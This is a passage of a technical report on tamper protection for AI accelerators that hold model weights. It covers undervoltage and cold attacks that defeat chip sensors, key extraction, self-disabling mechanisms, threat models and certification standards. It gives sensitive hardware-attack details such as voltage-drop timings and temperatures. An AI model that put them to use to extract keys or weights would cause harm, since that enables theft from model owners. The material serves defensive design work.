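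The attack needs access to the chip's power supply on the circuit board. The group tested it on AMD's Artix-7 and Kintex-7 and on Microchip's PolarFire SoC, all of them 28-nanometre chips with circuits that the customer can configure. A slow drop in voltage set off the alarms, but a fast one did not:

| Chip | Time for a drop that set off the alarm | Time for a drop that did not |
|---|---|---|
| AMD Kintex-7 | 400 milliseconds | 80 microseconds |
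| Microchip PolarFire SoC | 61.6 milliseconds | 430 nanoseconds |

AMD's sensor converts the voltage to a number before comparing it with a limit, and hibernation began before the sensor had finished. The PolarFire has a dedicated anti-tamper circuit, which the researchers set to erase the chip immediately. This circuit worked when the voltage fell slowly but did nothing during the fast drop. The attack succeeded more often when the circuit's clock was slower.

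Mitard and colleagues also tested two clock sensors from *On Borrowed Time* (2025), by Dumitru, Moos and colleagues. These sensors are meant to detect a stopped clock and then overwrite registers that hold secrets with random numbers. Both raised the alarm, but the registers kept their old data because a register needs a clock signal to accept a new value.

OpenTitan, the open-source root of trust, has the same weakness. Its software response takes hundreds of microseconds. Its fastest hardware response takes four cycles of a 24-megahertz clock, or 167 nanoseconds, so a faster voltage drop would finish before the response even with a perfect sensor. In the experiment, an 80-microsecond drop still succeeded because AMD's voltage sensor was too slow.

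Once a chip is in hibernation, the intruder can take as long as necessary to read it. The group used a laser to distinguish a register holding 0 from one holding 1. The group also recovered one byte of an AES key, which the chip had split into three random shares, by measuring the chip's response to radio-frequency signals. It did not extract a whole key, but says an attacker could repeat the measurement for the other bytes.

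In an earlier version of the paper, Mitard, Monfared and colleagues (2025) reported that a laser scan of one register bit took about 35 minutes. At that speed, reading a 256-bit key would take around six days. Reading all 118 MB on an H100's compute die would take more than 60,000 years, so keys are the realistic target.

The manufacturers accept the result. AMD's *Undervoltage-based Static Side-channel Attacks (“Chypnosis”) on FPGAs* says that the attack can work on any chip that lacks an effective response to low voltage. AMD believes that its Kintex-7 and Artix-7 chips are affected and is investigating 12 other product groups, including its Alveo accelerator cards. Microchip's *PSIRT-118* (2025) confirms that the PolarFire SoC is affected. However, Microchip considers it very unlikely that anyone could steal the keys that decrypt the chip's configuration file, because the chip uses them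 only during programming, which usually happens in a trusted place.

Nobody seems to have tried the attack on a data-centre GPU. Mitard and colleagues say configurable chips may be more vulnerable than fixed ones because they have more internal capacitance. However, a busy H100 would quickly drain its own board capacitors. With the 10 millifarads assumed above, the core voltage would fall from 0.8 to 0.45 volts in about four microseconds, 20 times as fast as the drop that defeated AMD's sensor.

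The intruder would then have to hold the voltage steady while the die leaked perhaps tens of amperes. The stopped die would no longer send refresh commands to the HBM, so the weights there would probably fade within seconds unless the stacks were cold or could refresh themselves. Hibernation therefore threatens the keys on the compute die more than the model in HBM. AMD calls it good practice to keep keys in registers only for a limited time, which would leave fewer for an intruder to find.

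### Erasing registers without a clock

Mitard and colleagues found a way to erase registers during hibernation. Many flip-flops, the circuits that each store one bit of a register, have a reset input that works without a clock. Connecting the alarm directly to this input cleared the data even at the reduced voltage.

Erasing a key by simply resetting all its bits to zero can leak information about it, because only the bits that were 1 switch, and the chip's power use at that moment can reveal how many there were.

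To prevent this, the group stores each bit in two flip-flops, one that resets to 0 and another that resets to 1. The chip randomly chooses which one holds the bit and which holds its opposite. During a reset, either both switch or neither does, and the random choice makes the two outcomes equally likely whatever the bit was. The chip generates the random numbers in advance, so the scheme does not depend on a generator that may fail at low voltage.

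The design stopped the attack on both manufacturers' chips. Adding it and the clock sensor to a small AES circuit raised the number of register bits from 535 to 1,294 and power use from 116 to 143 milliwatts. The maximum clock speed fell from 197 to 151 megahertz. AMD and Microchip both recommend a clock monitor with this kind of reset, although AMD says it has not confirmed that the approach works.

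On an H100 with encrypted HBM, storing 29 KB of round keys this way would take about 460,000 flip-flops, or roughly 0.02% of the chip's transistors. The slowdown could matter more. If the AES engines slowed by the same proportion as the test circuit, the chip would need about 155 of them instead of 120.

Ordinary SRAM cells have no reset input, so this method can't clear the 118 MB of data elsewhere on the die. Adding a reset input to every cell would make the memory take up more area. Since that data is at most 0.17% of a 70 GB model and very slow to read with a laser, most designers would probably accept the risk of exposing some weights. Users' prompts are much smaller than the model, so the memory could still hold a whole prompt.

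### How cold defeats the sensors

Dana and colleagues, including several of the researchers behind *Chypnosis*, then defeated the improved design. They installed its sensor and reset circuit in a version of OpenTitan running on an AMD Spartan-7. At room temperature, a rapid voltage drop triggered the sensor and the chip erased its AES key, but at −36 °C the same drop did not trigger the sensor and the key survived.

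The sensor monitors the clock with a delay line. In many chips made with 28-nanometre or newer processes, the delay line's gates slow down in the cold, so the sensor takes longer to react. The voltage fell too low before the sensor could raise the alarm. The chip also had a temperature alarm, but the group had set it to −40 °C.

That setting is realistic for military equipment that has to work in the Arctic. A data-centre accelerator never needs to run at −36 °C, so its maker could set the alarm a little above freezing. This would make the combined attack much harder, as long as the temperature sensor kept working.

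Extreme cold can disable that sensor too. When Dana and colleagues poured liquid nitrogen onto a 16-nanometre AMD chip, its internal clock stopped at about −100 °C. The temperature and voltage readings stayed at their last values, so they no longer reflected further cooling. A PolarFire chip stopped for more than five minutes, then resumed counting where it had left off once it warmed up. The cooling was slow enough for a working temperature alarm to respond before the clock stopped.

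As a countermeasure, the group surrounded the clock sensor with 1,500 small oscillators that act as heaters. In the −36 °C chamber, the heaters warmed the chip from −29 to −22.5 °C, enough for the sensor to detect the attack again. Power use rose from about 30 to 323 milliwatts, but the heaters switch on only when the chip is cold, and an accelerator could easily supply that much power. The group tested the heaters only against the combined attack at −36 °C.

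### What a response circuit must not depend on

The response circuit should not depend on outside power, the main clock or software, because an attacker with access to the circuit board can stop all three. It needs its own small energy store inside the package and a direct connection from the alarm to the reset inputs of the key registers. The sensors should also have to send a constant "all clear" signal to keep the keys in place, so that cutting a wire or freezing a sensor triggers the erasure.

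The voltage may also collapse before a sensor finishes its reading. Comparing the analogue voltage directly with a limit is faster than converting it to a number first. The 2025 version of *Chypnosis* suggests latches that change their function when the voltage falls, which would combine detection and erasure in one circuit, but nobody had yet built and tested them for this purpose. The paper also recommends running the chip's supply through the inner layers of the circuit board, where an intruder would have to drill to reach it.

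Data can survive a restart or a shutdown, so neither can replace erasure. Permanently disabling an accelerator, which Petrie and Aarne propose for some uses, is also not enough unless the chip destroys its keys first.

Chip makers should test the erasure at low voltage, at low temperature and with the clock stopped, and then read the memory to check that the data is gone. In the *Chypnosis* experiments, a test that checked only the clock sensors' alarms would have passed while the secret was still in the register.

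## Choosing detection and response for a given threat model

The appropriate response to the same tamper alarm can differ between settings. A cloud customer would want the accelerator to erase a model, while an arms inspector might want it to stop working permanently. The choice depends on who holds the chip, how long they can work on it unobserved and whether they mind being caught. It also depends on whether the defender fears data theft or later unauthorised use of the chip.

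### The attacker's resources and attitude

RAND sorts attackers into five levels of "operational capacity" and defines each of its security levels by the attackers it should stop.

| Level | Typical operations |
|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random |
| OC2 | Professionals looking for easy opportunities |
| OC3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies and disgruntled employees |
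| OC4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies, which can run more than 100 a year |
| OC5 | The handful of operations that the most capable states treat as top priority |

The SL5 Task Force compares an OC5 operation to 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of public knowledge. They work for years with up to $1 billion and can use infrastructure and access that their state has built up over decades. Such an attacker could ruin 1,000 accelerators in practice runs, at $30,000 each, for 3% of a $1 billion budget. Several ion-beam machines would add less than 1%. Equipment prices therefore wouldn't stop this attacker, but the defender can still limit how long the attacker spends with a chip that holds the model.

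RAND's levels describe resources more than access. RAND puts employees in OC3, but it also lists bribery, extortion and planting a job candidate among the ways to steal model weights. A technician recruited by a state has both an employee's access and the laboratory of an OC5 attacker.

Attackers also differ in how much they fear discovery. O'Gara and colleagues use a scale with three settings. In the "minimally adversarial" setting, attackers spend little and are very anxious to avoid discovery. In the "covertly adversarial" setting, they spend heavily but still want to stay hidden. In the "openly adversarial" setting, they spend heavily and don't care who knows. A seal that shows tampering can deter covert attackers, but it won't stop open ones from breaking it.

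### Past use, future use and stolen data

In FlexHEG, a proposal for accelerators that can prove how developers use them, the response to tampering depends on the defender's goal. According to Petrie and Aarne, tamper evidence can be enough to verify past use. Suppose a laboratory says it trained no model above an agreed size, and its accelerators' logs are consistent with that claim. An inspector who finds a damaged enclosure can reject that chip's log and investigate. The chip doesn't have to react during the tampering, as long as the damage is still visible at the next inspection.

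To guarantee how a chip will be used in the future, tamper protection must permanently disable it before the owner can remove its limits. An owner who has decided to break an agreement openly will otherwise remove the limits and keep using the chip, even if the seal shows tampering.

If the threat is data theft, the chip must erase its data and keys before the thief can read them. It must also report the tampering, because staff might otherwise load another model onto an accelerator that an intruder has altered.

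The number of chips an attacker needs also matters. Suppose a state can defeat the protection on one accelerator in 20, and the other 19 erase or disable themselves. If one accelerator holds the whole model, a thief needs only one success, and the chance of getting it in 20 attempts is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

To train a banned model on 10,000 accelerators, the same state would have to attack about 200,000 of them, worth $6 billion. The protection is therefore weak against theft but strong against large-scale evasion. If reporting alerts the owner to the first failed attempt, and the owner prevents any more, the thief's chance of success falls to 5%.

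### Ways to disable an accelerator

O'Gara and colleagues point out that information is easier to destroy than function. A chip can delete a key in nanoseconds, but its transistors stay intact, and a determined owner may find a way to use them again.

Petrie and Aarne's simplest option is overvoltage, in which large capacitors charge during normal operation and discharge into critical parts of the chip after an alarm. This requires no change to the main die, so a manufacturer could add it to existing designs. It may also need little energy. With the 10 millifarads of board capacitance assumed earlier, half a millifarad charged to 48 volts could raise the core supply from 0.8 to about 3 volts, ignoring the current the chip draws. Nobody appears to have published a test on a data-centre accelerator of whether so brief a surge would reliably ruin a large die.

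Antifuses are tiny connections that start open and close permanently when a high voltage is applied. Chips already use them for memory that can be written only once. A designer could spread thousands or millions of them through an accelerator so that it works only with a particular pattern of open and closed antifuses. After an alarm, the chip would close many more to disable itself. An intruder with an ion beam might repair a few connections, but not thousands on every chip. Antifuses have two drawbacks: the chip maker has to design them in, and writing them takes time. If each one takes ten microseconds and the chip writes 100 at once, writing a million takes a tenth of a second.

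Nanothermite is a mixture of very fine reactive particles. A thin layer on the die would burn through the circuits when an electrical pulse ignited it. Petrie and Aarne call this option more experimental. The layer would also put a fire hazard inside every rack.

*Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs* (2025), a talk at the BSides Las Vegas security conference, proposed small commercial detonators as a cheaper alternative and argued that physical destruction gives stronger guarantees than zeroization. Licensed specialists ran eight tests with different explosives and arrangements on NVIDIA's P100, an older data-centre GPU. Four tests destroyed the chip and one knocked it off the board. In the other three, the chip survived or the result was unclear. The talk concluded that a well-placed charge is effective, but a single success with an arrangement doesn't show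 how often that arrangement would fail. An operator would also need permits, trained staff, safe containment and approval for shipping.

The gentlest option is to destroy a key that the chip needs in order to start. O'Gara and colleagues note that some commercial security modules already do this. The key could come from a physically unclonable function in the enclosure, so that damage to the enclosure destroys the key. Petrie and Aarne object that if the key protects firmware that is the same on every chip, a state needs to obtain that firmware only once, perhaps from one disloyal employee of the manufacturer, to revive all its chips. Encrypting settings unique to each chip, such as the calibration of its connections, would force the state to work out the settings for each chip separately, unless it also obtained the manufacturer's tuning procedure.

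| Method | Maturity | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Overvoltage | Simple parts, no published test on a large accelerator | May leave parts of the chip working |
| Antifuses | Common as memory, untried for disabling a whole accelerator | Needs a new chip design |
| Nanothermite | Experimental | Fire and handling risks |
| Detonator | Mature component, eight mixed tests on GPUs | Danger to staff, permits and shipping |
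| Loss of a start-up key | In use in security modules | Leaked firmware or settings could revive the chip |

A complete enclosure that both wipes secrets and disables the chip is still early in development. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, proposes a three-year programme of about $30 million to develop one, along with the processor that checks how the chip is used. The goal is a prototype that works in a realistic environment, which industry would then have to turn into a product.

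### What false alarms cost

An operator with 100,000 accelerators gets about 27 false alarms a day at the rate assumed earlier, one per accelerator every ten years. The cost of each one depends on the response. Suppose an erasure takes a tray of eight accelerators out of service for four hours, at $3 per accelerator-hour, while two people inspect it for an hour and a half, at $100 an hour each. Each false alarm then costs about $400. If the response disables the accelerator, the operator also loses a $30,000 chip.

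| | Erase and reload | Loss of the chip |
|---|---|---|
| One false alarm | $400 | $30,000 |
| One day | $11,000 | $820,000 |
| One year | $4 million | $300 million |

The chips lost each year are worth a tenth of the fleet's $3 billion value. Petrie and Aarne guess that developers might accept 1–2% in extra costs under ordinary conditions. Losing no more than 1% of the chips over a four-year life would require each chip to average at most one false alarm every 400 years.

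Training is more sensitive to interruptions, because thousands of accelerators work in step and usually have to stop together. Meta's Llama 3 training run, which Petrie and Aarne use as an example, had 466 interruptions in 54 days on 16,000 H100s, or between eight and nine a day. One false alarm per chip every ten years would add about four more a day.

If a single run used all 100,000 accelerators and each false alarm set it back ten minutes, including work lost since the last saved copy, the run would lose about four and a half hours a day, or 19% of its time. At $3 per accelerator-hour, that is almost $1.4 million a day, more than the value of 27 chips. Erasure is therefore cheap for a fleet of machines that serve users separately, but not for one very large training run. Keeping the loss below 1% would require no more than one false alarm per chip every 190 years.

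The operator can limit the harm from false alarms by reserving drastic responses for strong evidence. If two kinds of sensor each give one false alarm a year and their errors are independent, both will go off within a second of each other only about once in 16 million years on a given chip. But a power surge could set off both, and an intruder who disables one could prevent any response that requires both. A sensible compromise is to let any one sensor trigger erasure but require more than one to go off before the chip destroys itself.

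An attacker who wants to delay a rival's research might also set off the response on purpose, using a heat gun or a disturbance in the power supply to make the accelerators erase themselves. If the response disables the accelerators instead, setting off every alarm in a rack of 72 would destroy more than $2 million of hardware. Staff could also react to repeated false alarms by raising the thresholds or switching off the sensors, which would help a later thief. The response circuit should not accept commands over the network, since a software flaw could then let someone disable the whole fleet at once.

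### Reporting tampering with an "all OK" signal

An accelerator that has just erased its keys may have no power or network connection to send an alert, and an intruder can cut a cable. Petrie and Aarne therefore suggest that each accelerator frequently send an "all OK" signal, so that staff can investigate any chip that stops sending it.

The chip has to sign each signal, and the receiver should include a new random number in each request so that an intruder can't replay a recorded one. If the chip erases its signing key after an alarm, it can't produce another valid signal.

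If each of 100,000 accelerators sends a signal every ten seconds, they send 864 million a day. If the network loses one in a million, staff would have to investigate 864 missing signals a day. Waiting for three misses in a row would remove nearly all of these, provided the losses are independent, but would delay the report by about 30 seconds. That is far too slow to stop a theft, so the chip must erase its data without waiting for anyone to notice the missing signals.

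If a signal is missing, the owner should withhold new data keys until someone has inspected the accelerator. An intruder who extracts the signal's key without triggering an alarm can keep sending "all OK".

### How four situations differ

| | Who holds the chip | Time alone with it | Does the attacker mind being caught? | Main fear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guarded laboratory data centre | The model's owner | Minutes | Until the data is out | Theft |
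| Rented facility | A cloud operator | Hours, on many visits | Yes | Theft |
| State under a treaty | The possible attacker | Months or years | Only while cheating in secret | Unauthorised use |
| Stolen device | A thief | No limit | No | Theft, then use |

### A guarded laboratory facing OC5

In a data centre that follows the SL5 Standard, visitors enter the most secure areas through a pair of interlocking doors. Only people with the highest internal clearance may be there unescorted, and at least two of them must be present at all times. An intruder therefore has to be a trusted employee with a cooperative or distracted colleague, or someone who forces a way in. RAND's list of physical attacks includes an armed break-in and a military takeover.

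The accelerator has to detect voltage disturbances in under a microsecond, because glitches and sudden voltage drops can be that short. Guards would arrive too late to stop such an attack. If a glitch made an H100 send out a 70 GB model at 4 GB per second, it could send 17 complete copies in the five minutes before a guard arrived. Attacks with lasers or ion beams take hours to prepare, so an alarm when someone opens the tray or removes the cooler would give guards time to arrive. The chip should still erase its data at that first alarm, because the intruder might be armed or have help from a guard.

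The system should respond by erasing the data, reporting the alarm and locking the doors. Disabling the chip would add little, because the owner can reload the model after an inspection and has no reason to fear its own later use of the chip. Ruining the chip could also make it harder for investigators to work out what the intruder did.

The thief would then have to get the data out of the building. The standard requires hardware that limits how fast data can leave a Weight Enclave, but lets each organisation choose the limit. At one megabit per second, 70 GB would take six and a half days to transfer. The thief could instead carry the whole model out on a memory card in a pocket, so searches at the door are still necessary.

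### A disloyal technician in a rented facility

The owner of a model in a rented data centre can't choose the guards or search the staff. Technicians there open trays as part of their job, and one who tampers with an accelerator will want to avoid being fired, so the most likely attack is one that looks like a repair. If 5% of accelerators need attention each year, a group of 1,000 will need about one repair a week. The technician only has to wait for a suitable fault or cause one.

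The sensors must therefore cover the whole tray, including the CPU's memory sockets, where someone can fit an interposer within minutes. They also have to work with the power off. The chip should erase its data within microseconds of losing power and require a new key from the owner, not the operator, when it restarts. The "all OK" signal should also go straight to the owner. O'Gara and colleagues suggest pairing components so that they authenticate each other and do not work with a swapped part.

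For authorised repairs, the owner could move the model elsewhere and let the tray open without an alarm. The owner should give the tray a new data key only after someone they trust has inspected it. The inspection takes time, but without it the repair procedure would be the easiest way around the sensors.

Tamper evidence is useful here because the technician fears being caught. If each secret visit has a 20% chance of leaving a trace that an inspector will find, ten visits have a combined chance of

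1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%.

The response should again be erasure and a report, this time to a customer who may be hundreds of kilometres away. Permanently disabling the accelerator would destroy the operator's property and give a disgruntled technician an easy way to cause damage.

### Accelerators held by a state under a treaty

Under a treaty, the attacking state may employ the guards and may have helped to design the accelerators' protection. It can also practise on its own accelerators. Petrie and Aarne expect a covert effort to involve hundreds of specialists and an open effort to involve thousands.

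While the state wants to appear compliant, inspectors can rely on random checks. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, of the flexHEG series, propose a register of chips, surprise visits, tamper-resistant cameras and logs of every time a chip loses power. Suppose a state has altered 1,000 of its 100,000 accelerators. If inspectors examine 300 at random and recognise every altered chip, their chance of finding at least one is

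1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

If the state has altered only ten accelerators, the chance of detection is about 3%. Random inspection therefore works against large-scale cheating, but not against the theft of a model that another country has entrusted to these accelerators, because Aarne and Petrie note that extracting a powerful model may require only one compromised device. Any chip that holds such a model needs the same fast erasure as in the laboratory.

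The enclosure has to preserve evidence of tampering between inspections, which could be months apart. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a system that could use existing hardware. The system requires guarding and inspection, and does not rely on seals, physically unclonable functions or signing keys alone to defend against tampering. This is prudent because a state has time to learn how to copy a seal.

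If the state breaks the treaty openly, inspectors lose access and only the chips can enforce the limits. Each chip must detect an attempt to reach its enforcement circuit, even after years on a shelf, and disable itself before the intruder gets there. A monitor that uses ten microwatts needs about 950 joules over three years, less than a coin battery holds. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that a complete loss of power should trigger the same response as tampering. This would prevent a state from letting the battery run down and then opening the chip, but the owner would lose any chip that someone forgot to recharge.

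Aarne and Petrie also discuss operating licences, which a chip needs to keep running. If inspectors can't find a chip, they can decline to renew its licence. Withholding a licence is easier to accept than using explosives or nanothermite, and a mistake can be reversed. But the circuit that checks the licence becomes the obvious target, so it still needs a tamper response that disables the accelerator.

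Testing is essential, because a disablement mechanism that would fail to fire looks the same as a working one until someone tampers with the device. Aarne and Petrie propose testing one in every 1,000 finished devices, including its self-disablement. If a factory produced 1,000 compromised devices, the tested sample would have a 63% chance of including at least one of them. A state may also worry that a rival has hidden a way to trigger the mechanism remotely. Several countries would probably have to examine the design before any of them accepted chips that can destroy themselves.

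### A stolen device outside any data centre

A thief who steals an accelerator can work on it for years, and nobody will hear an alarm from its sensors. The theft usually cuts the power, so the chip should treat power loss as tampering and use its own energy store to erase its keys and on-chip memory. The weights in hot HBM would probably fade within seconds, but encrypting them removes the need to rely on that.

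A stolen chip still holds whatever it stores without power, such as its identity key. When the "all OK" signal stops, the owner removes the chip from the list of trusted devices and asks the manufacturer to revoke its certificate. Extracting a key with a laser takes hours or days even for a prepared laboratory, so revocation within an hour should be fast enough. If the owner releases data keys only over a network after attestation, the thief then can't use the chip's identity key to get the model.

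Protection is much harder for a device that must start without a network, such as a military drone or a robot in a remote mine, because it has to carry both the encrypted model and the means to decrypt it. A thief can leave the device switched off while cutting into it, so the designer needs either a battery-powered alarm or an enclosure that generates the key. If the device doesn't have to start on its own, the owner could require a person to supply part of the key at each start.

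Disabling the chip makes sense against a thief if the owner also fears its later use, perhaps because export rules forbid its sale to the thief's country. For a single $30,000 accelerator, requiring a key at startup is probably enough, because getting the chip working again would cost the thief far more than it is worth.

### Whether guards and shielded rooms are enough

A company that already plans to build an SL5 data centre has reason to question whether it also needs tamper-protected chips. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concludes that proven technologies are enough to build facilities today that protect trained models against the most advanced states. The design strictly separates the parts of the system, uses one-way data links and restricts physical access. Building protection into a new accelerator could take years, and there is no public record of anyone stealing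 a model by opening an accelerator. Spending on better doors and vetting might therefore prevent more thefts than spending on tamper protection.

This is a good argument about what to do first, but a weaker reason to leave the chip unprotected. RAND's 2024 report said that SL5 was not yet achievable, and its 2026 design achieves that level by keeping the software fixed and limiting connectivity. RAND recommends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, not for general use. Most operators are building something less strict. According to IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a think-tank report, the AI data centres now under construction are not on track to be secure against advanced states.

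Insiders are the best reason to protect the chip as well as the facility. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) lists sophisticated insiders and nation-states among the threats to AI data centers. Walls and shielding don't stop someone who is allowed inside. The SL5 Task Force doubts that private companies can vet their staff well enough without government help, and lists this as an open question. An escort can watch a technician, but may not recognise an interposer or notice a very short glitch.

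Supply-chain threats only partly justify chip-level protection. A sealed package with a working alarm can reveal tampering between the factory and the data centre, where the company's guards are not present. But someone who alters the design or the manufacturing process can leave out the alarm or add a hidden way around it. X-ray examination, electrical tests and trustworthy suppliers are better defences against such changes than any sensor on the finished chip.

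RAND also asks for eight independent security layers at SL5, and warns that strength against one kind of attack doesn't make up for weakness against another. Suppose guards stop 90% of attempts to tamper with an accelerator, and the chip's own defences also stop 90%. If the two fail independently, 1% of attempts succeed. But if the attacker can switch off both in 5% of attempts, for instance because one administrator controls the building's alarms and the chip's settings, about 6% succeed. Chip protection therefore helps much more when the people who control it don't also control the building's security.

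The balance between physical security and chip protection depends on who controls the building. In a laboratory's own data centre, guards and restricted access should come first, because they are available sooner and also prevent the slow attacks that chip sensors handle badly. Chip protection then defends against an insider who needs only a few minutes of access. A customer in a rented facility has to rely on chip protection much more. If the device is stolen, or a state has expelled the inspectors, the defender has no guards and must rely on the chip's protection alone.

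## Enclosing and certifying a whole accelerator

An operator who has to rely on the chip's own protection needs its shields, sensors and erasure circuits to work together. Gekker and colleagues propose combining them in a secure weight module, a device that stores a model's weights and does all the computation on them inside one tamper boundary. The device accepts prompts and returns answers, but it has no command for reading the weights.

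Nobody appears to have built an enclosed and certified whole accelerator. In the group's survey, the project scored 0.03 for cost-effectiveness, compared with 2.29 for the top project, a public library of security guides. The score is importance divided by expected effort, then by the number of existing projects plus one.

### What the module would contain

Confidential computing on a GPU depends on dozens of hardware and software components, and a flaw in any one of them can expose the weights. The secure weight module would contain only circuits for running a trained model, with no operating system, drivers or general-purpose instructions. Gekker and colleagues hope the device would be simple enough for formal verification, a mathematical proof that the design has certain security properties. Such a proof is probably impractical for an ordinary GPU.

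The chip's memory would have two parts. One is a weight store, which the owner writes once and the chip can afterwards only read. The other part holds inputs, intermediate results and outputs. Fixed pathways connect the two, so no instruction can copy a weight straight into the output area.

Fixed pathways are not enough on their own, because multiplication can also copy a weight. Suppose a layer turns the inputs *a* and *b* into

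2*a* + 5*b* and 3*a* + 7*b*.

If *a* is 1 and *b* is 0, the results are 2 and 3, which are two of the layer's weights. The module must therefore stop users from choosing the input to a single layer and reading its result. Inference-only instructions could do this by running all the layers in a fixed order and releasing only the finished answer.

The SL5 Task Force calls the general problem a composition attack, in which someone combines permitted operations to leak data. It says current accelerators have no mechanism to prevent this. As one remedy, it suggests merging many small operations into larger programs and verifying that those programs cannot leak the weights, alone or in combination.

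An integrity monitor would continuously check that the chip is executing only valid operations and raise a fault if it detects an invalid one. The monitor has to be independent of the circuits it checks, because a single glitch could otherwise disable both.

Gekker and colleagues describe the weight store as on-chip memory, but a 70 GB model would fill the on-chip memory of about 600 H100s. An early version would more likely keep the weights encrypted in HBM. Writing them only once would simplify the encryption, because data that never changes does not need a new version number for each write. If the chip also uses a new key for each model, an intruder has no older data to put back.

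Gekker and colleagues give a performance loss of under 10% as an example target. Tagging every 64 bytes of memory could by itself cause a larger loss, so the chip would need fewer tags. They expect the accelerator's design to limit performance more than the security features do. That seems likely, since a specialised chip has to compete with GPUs that get faster every generation.

The restriction to inference also leaves much of a laboratory's work unprotected, because training and fine-tuning have to change the weights and some research has to inspect them. The SL5 Task Force's main example is a company whose models do AI research. Such a company would need other protection for the machines that train its models.

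### Why it is harder than a hardware security module

The existing product closest to a secure weight module is the hardware security module (HSM). Entrust's *nShield 5s Hardware Security Module FIPS 140-3 Non-Proprietary Security Policy* (2026) describes a current HSM, a plug-in card built around a single embedded processor. The card's boundary consists of a heat sink and the outer edge of the resin around the electronics. A secure weight module would have to enclose a full GPU, remove far more heat, and pass far more data across its boundary.

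An HSM's secret is also easier to protect. The HSM uses a key to sign or decrypt data, and decades of research give good reason to believe that the results do not reveal the key. Gekker and colleagues say that no comparable body of research exists for AI models. A model's answers necessarily contain information about the model, because they are computed from its weights.

Restricting the output limits how quickly this information can leak. If a model chooses each token from 128,000 possibilities, one token carries at most

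log₂(128,000) ≈ 17 bits.

A 70 GB model contains 560 billion bits, so leaking it all as text would take at least 33 billion tokens. If the device also returned a 16-bit probability for every possible token, each step would release 256 KB, and about 270,000 steps would leak the whole model. Gekker and colleagues therefore suggest returning only the few most likely tokens, withholding the model's written reasoning, adding noise and looking for suspicious patterns of questions.

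These limits matter less if the thief only wants a model that behaves similarly. The thief can then use distillation, which means training a second model on the first one's answers. This takes only ordinary access to the model, without physical access to the hardware. Adding noise to the answers makes them less useful for distillation, but also for paying customers. Gekker and colleagues list distillation as an open problem that the field must solve before the module can deliver its full benefit.

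The module would still prevent theft of the original model, which is worth more than an imitation. A thief with the weights can run an exact copy and remove its safeguards with a little further training.

### The estimate of 18 months to four years

Gekker and colleagues report estimates that tamper resistance against states will take 18 months to four years to develop. They attribute these estimates to unnamed "leading firms" and cite Sommerhalder's *Hardware Security Module* (2023), a five-page survey of the uses, market and certification of HSMs, which contains no such estimate.

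The figure also does not appear in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (2025), an essay by Nevo, one of the agenda's senior authors. It may come from a forecast by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, but Gekker and colleagues do not cite that forecast. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* describes the forecast as covering three threat models, with protections of increasing difficulty.

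Petrie and Aarne give a similar range of one to four years for changing the leading accelerators, but they call it a rough estimate and note that NVIDIA does not publish its design schedules. The estimate of 18 months to four years is best treated as informal opinion until someone identifies the firms and what they were asked. It also covers only the tamper resistance, and Gekker and colleagues think the complete module is probably several years from production.

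### What FIPS 140-3 requires

A buyer cannot judge a sealed device by looking at it, and opening it destroys the protection, so buyers of HSMs rely on independent laboratories to test them against FIPS 140-3. The table is based on AMD's summary of the standard's physical requirements.

| Level | Physical requirements | What an intruder might still do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Production-grade parts with a standard protective coating | Open the device unnoticed |
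| 2 | Tamper evidence, and a casing or coating that hides the internal workings | Open the device and take the data before anyone inspects it |
| 3 | A strong enclosure, with detection and erasure at covers and doors. Openings must resist probes, and the device must either protect itself against abnormal voltage and temperature or pass tests under them | Cut through a wall that has no sensor |
| 4 | Detection and response over the whole enclosure, built-in protection against abnormal conditions, and protection against deliberate faults | Use a hole too small, or a fault too fast, for the sensors |

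Level 4 mainly adds the requirement that tamper detection cover every surface. This matters for an accelerator because an attacker can drill through the enclosure instead of opening its door. But level 4 certification does not guarantee a fine mesh, since HP's coarse one passed at that level under FIPS 140-2.

The erasure rule covers "sensitive security parameters" (keys, passwords and similar values), which do not include model weights. A manufacturer could certify an accelerator's root of trust at level 4 and leave 80 GB of plaintext weights outside the certified boundary. A contract for a secure weight module would have to require that the boundary include the compute cores and their memory, and that the weights be treated as secrets to erase.

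A device's overall level can also differ from its level for physical security. NIST's *Certificate #5052*, for the SafeCase Security Module, gives an overall level of 2 but level 3 for physical security. It marks non-invasive security, which covers attacks such as power measurement, as not applicable. Entrust also marks this category as not applicable for the nShield 5s, which is level 3 overall. A buyer would therefore learn little from either rating about protection against electromagnetic probes.

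Gekker and colleagues want specifications that go beyond FIPS 140-3 because that standard was not explicitly written with nation-state attackers in mind. The *Chypnosis* experiments suggest that the new specifications should define voltage tests by how fast the voltage falls as well as how far.

### How Common Criteria laboratories score an attack

Common Criteria is an international certification scheme that many governments recognise. For smart cards and similar devices, its laboratories look for attacks that work and score the effort each one takes. They score developing the attack separately from repeating it on a new device, and in both cases give points for time, expertise, knowledge of the design, equipment and the number of sample devices.

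Suppose an expert with an ion-beam machine needs six weeks to work out how to read a key, and a few days to do it again:

| Factor | Developing the attack | Repeating it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 5 (over a month) | 4 (under a week) |
| Expertise | 5 (expert) | 4 (expert) |
| Knowledge of the design | 2 (restricted documents) | 2 (restricted documents) |
| Samples | 0 (fewer than ten) | 0 (fewer than ten) |
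| Equipment | 5 (bespoke) | 6 (bespoke) |
| Total | 17 | 16 |

The total is 33. A device qualifies for the highest rating if every successful attack the laboratory finds scores at least 31, so this device could receive that rating even though one person can extract its key in six weeks.

The scores are more informative than a FIPS level because they describe the resources an attack requires. But they stop increasing at a level of resources well below a state's. An attack gets five points for development time whether it takes five weeks or five years to develop. An OC5 attacker could carry out many attacks that score far above 31.

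### The record of certified devices

In April 2025 Petrie and Aarne counted four devices on sale with a level 4 rating, from IBM and Private Machines, a smaller American company. Neither company publishes much about its tamper protection. According to CircuitNet, IBM worked with Gore, a materials company, to develop the package for one of its level 4 coprocessors.

No newer count seems to be available, and the number may have changed. The US certification programme planned to move all remaining FIPS 140-2 certificates to a historical list in September 2026, so a device certified only under that standard would no longer have a current certificate. No data-centre accelerator appears to have a level 4 certificate that covers its compute cores.

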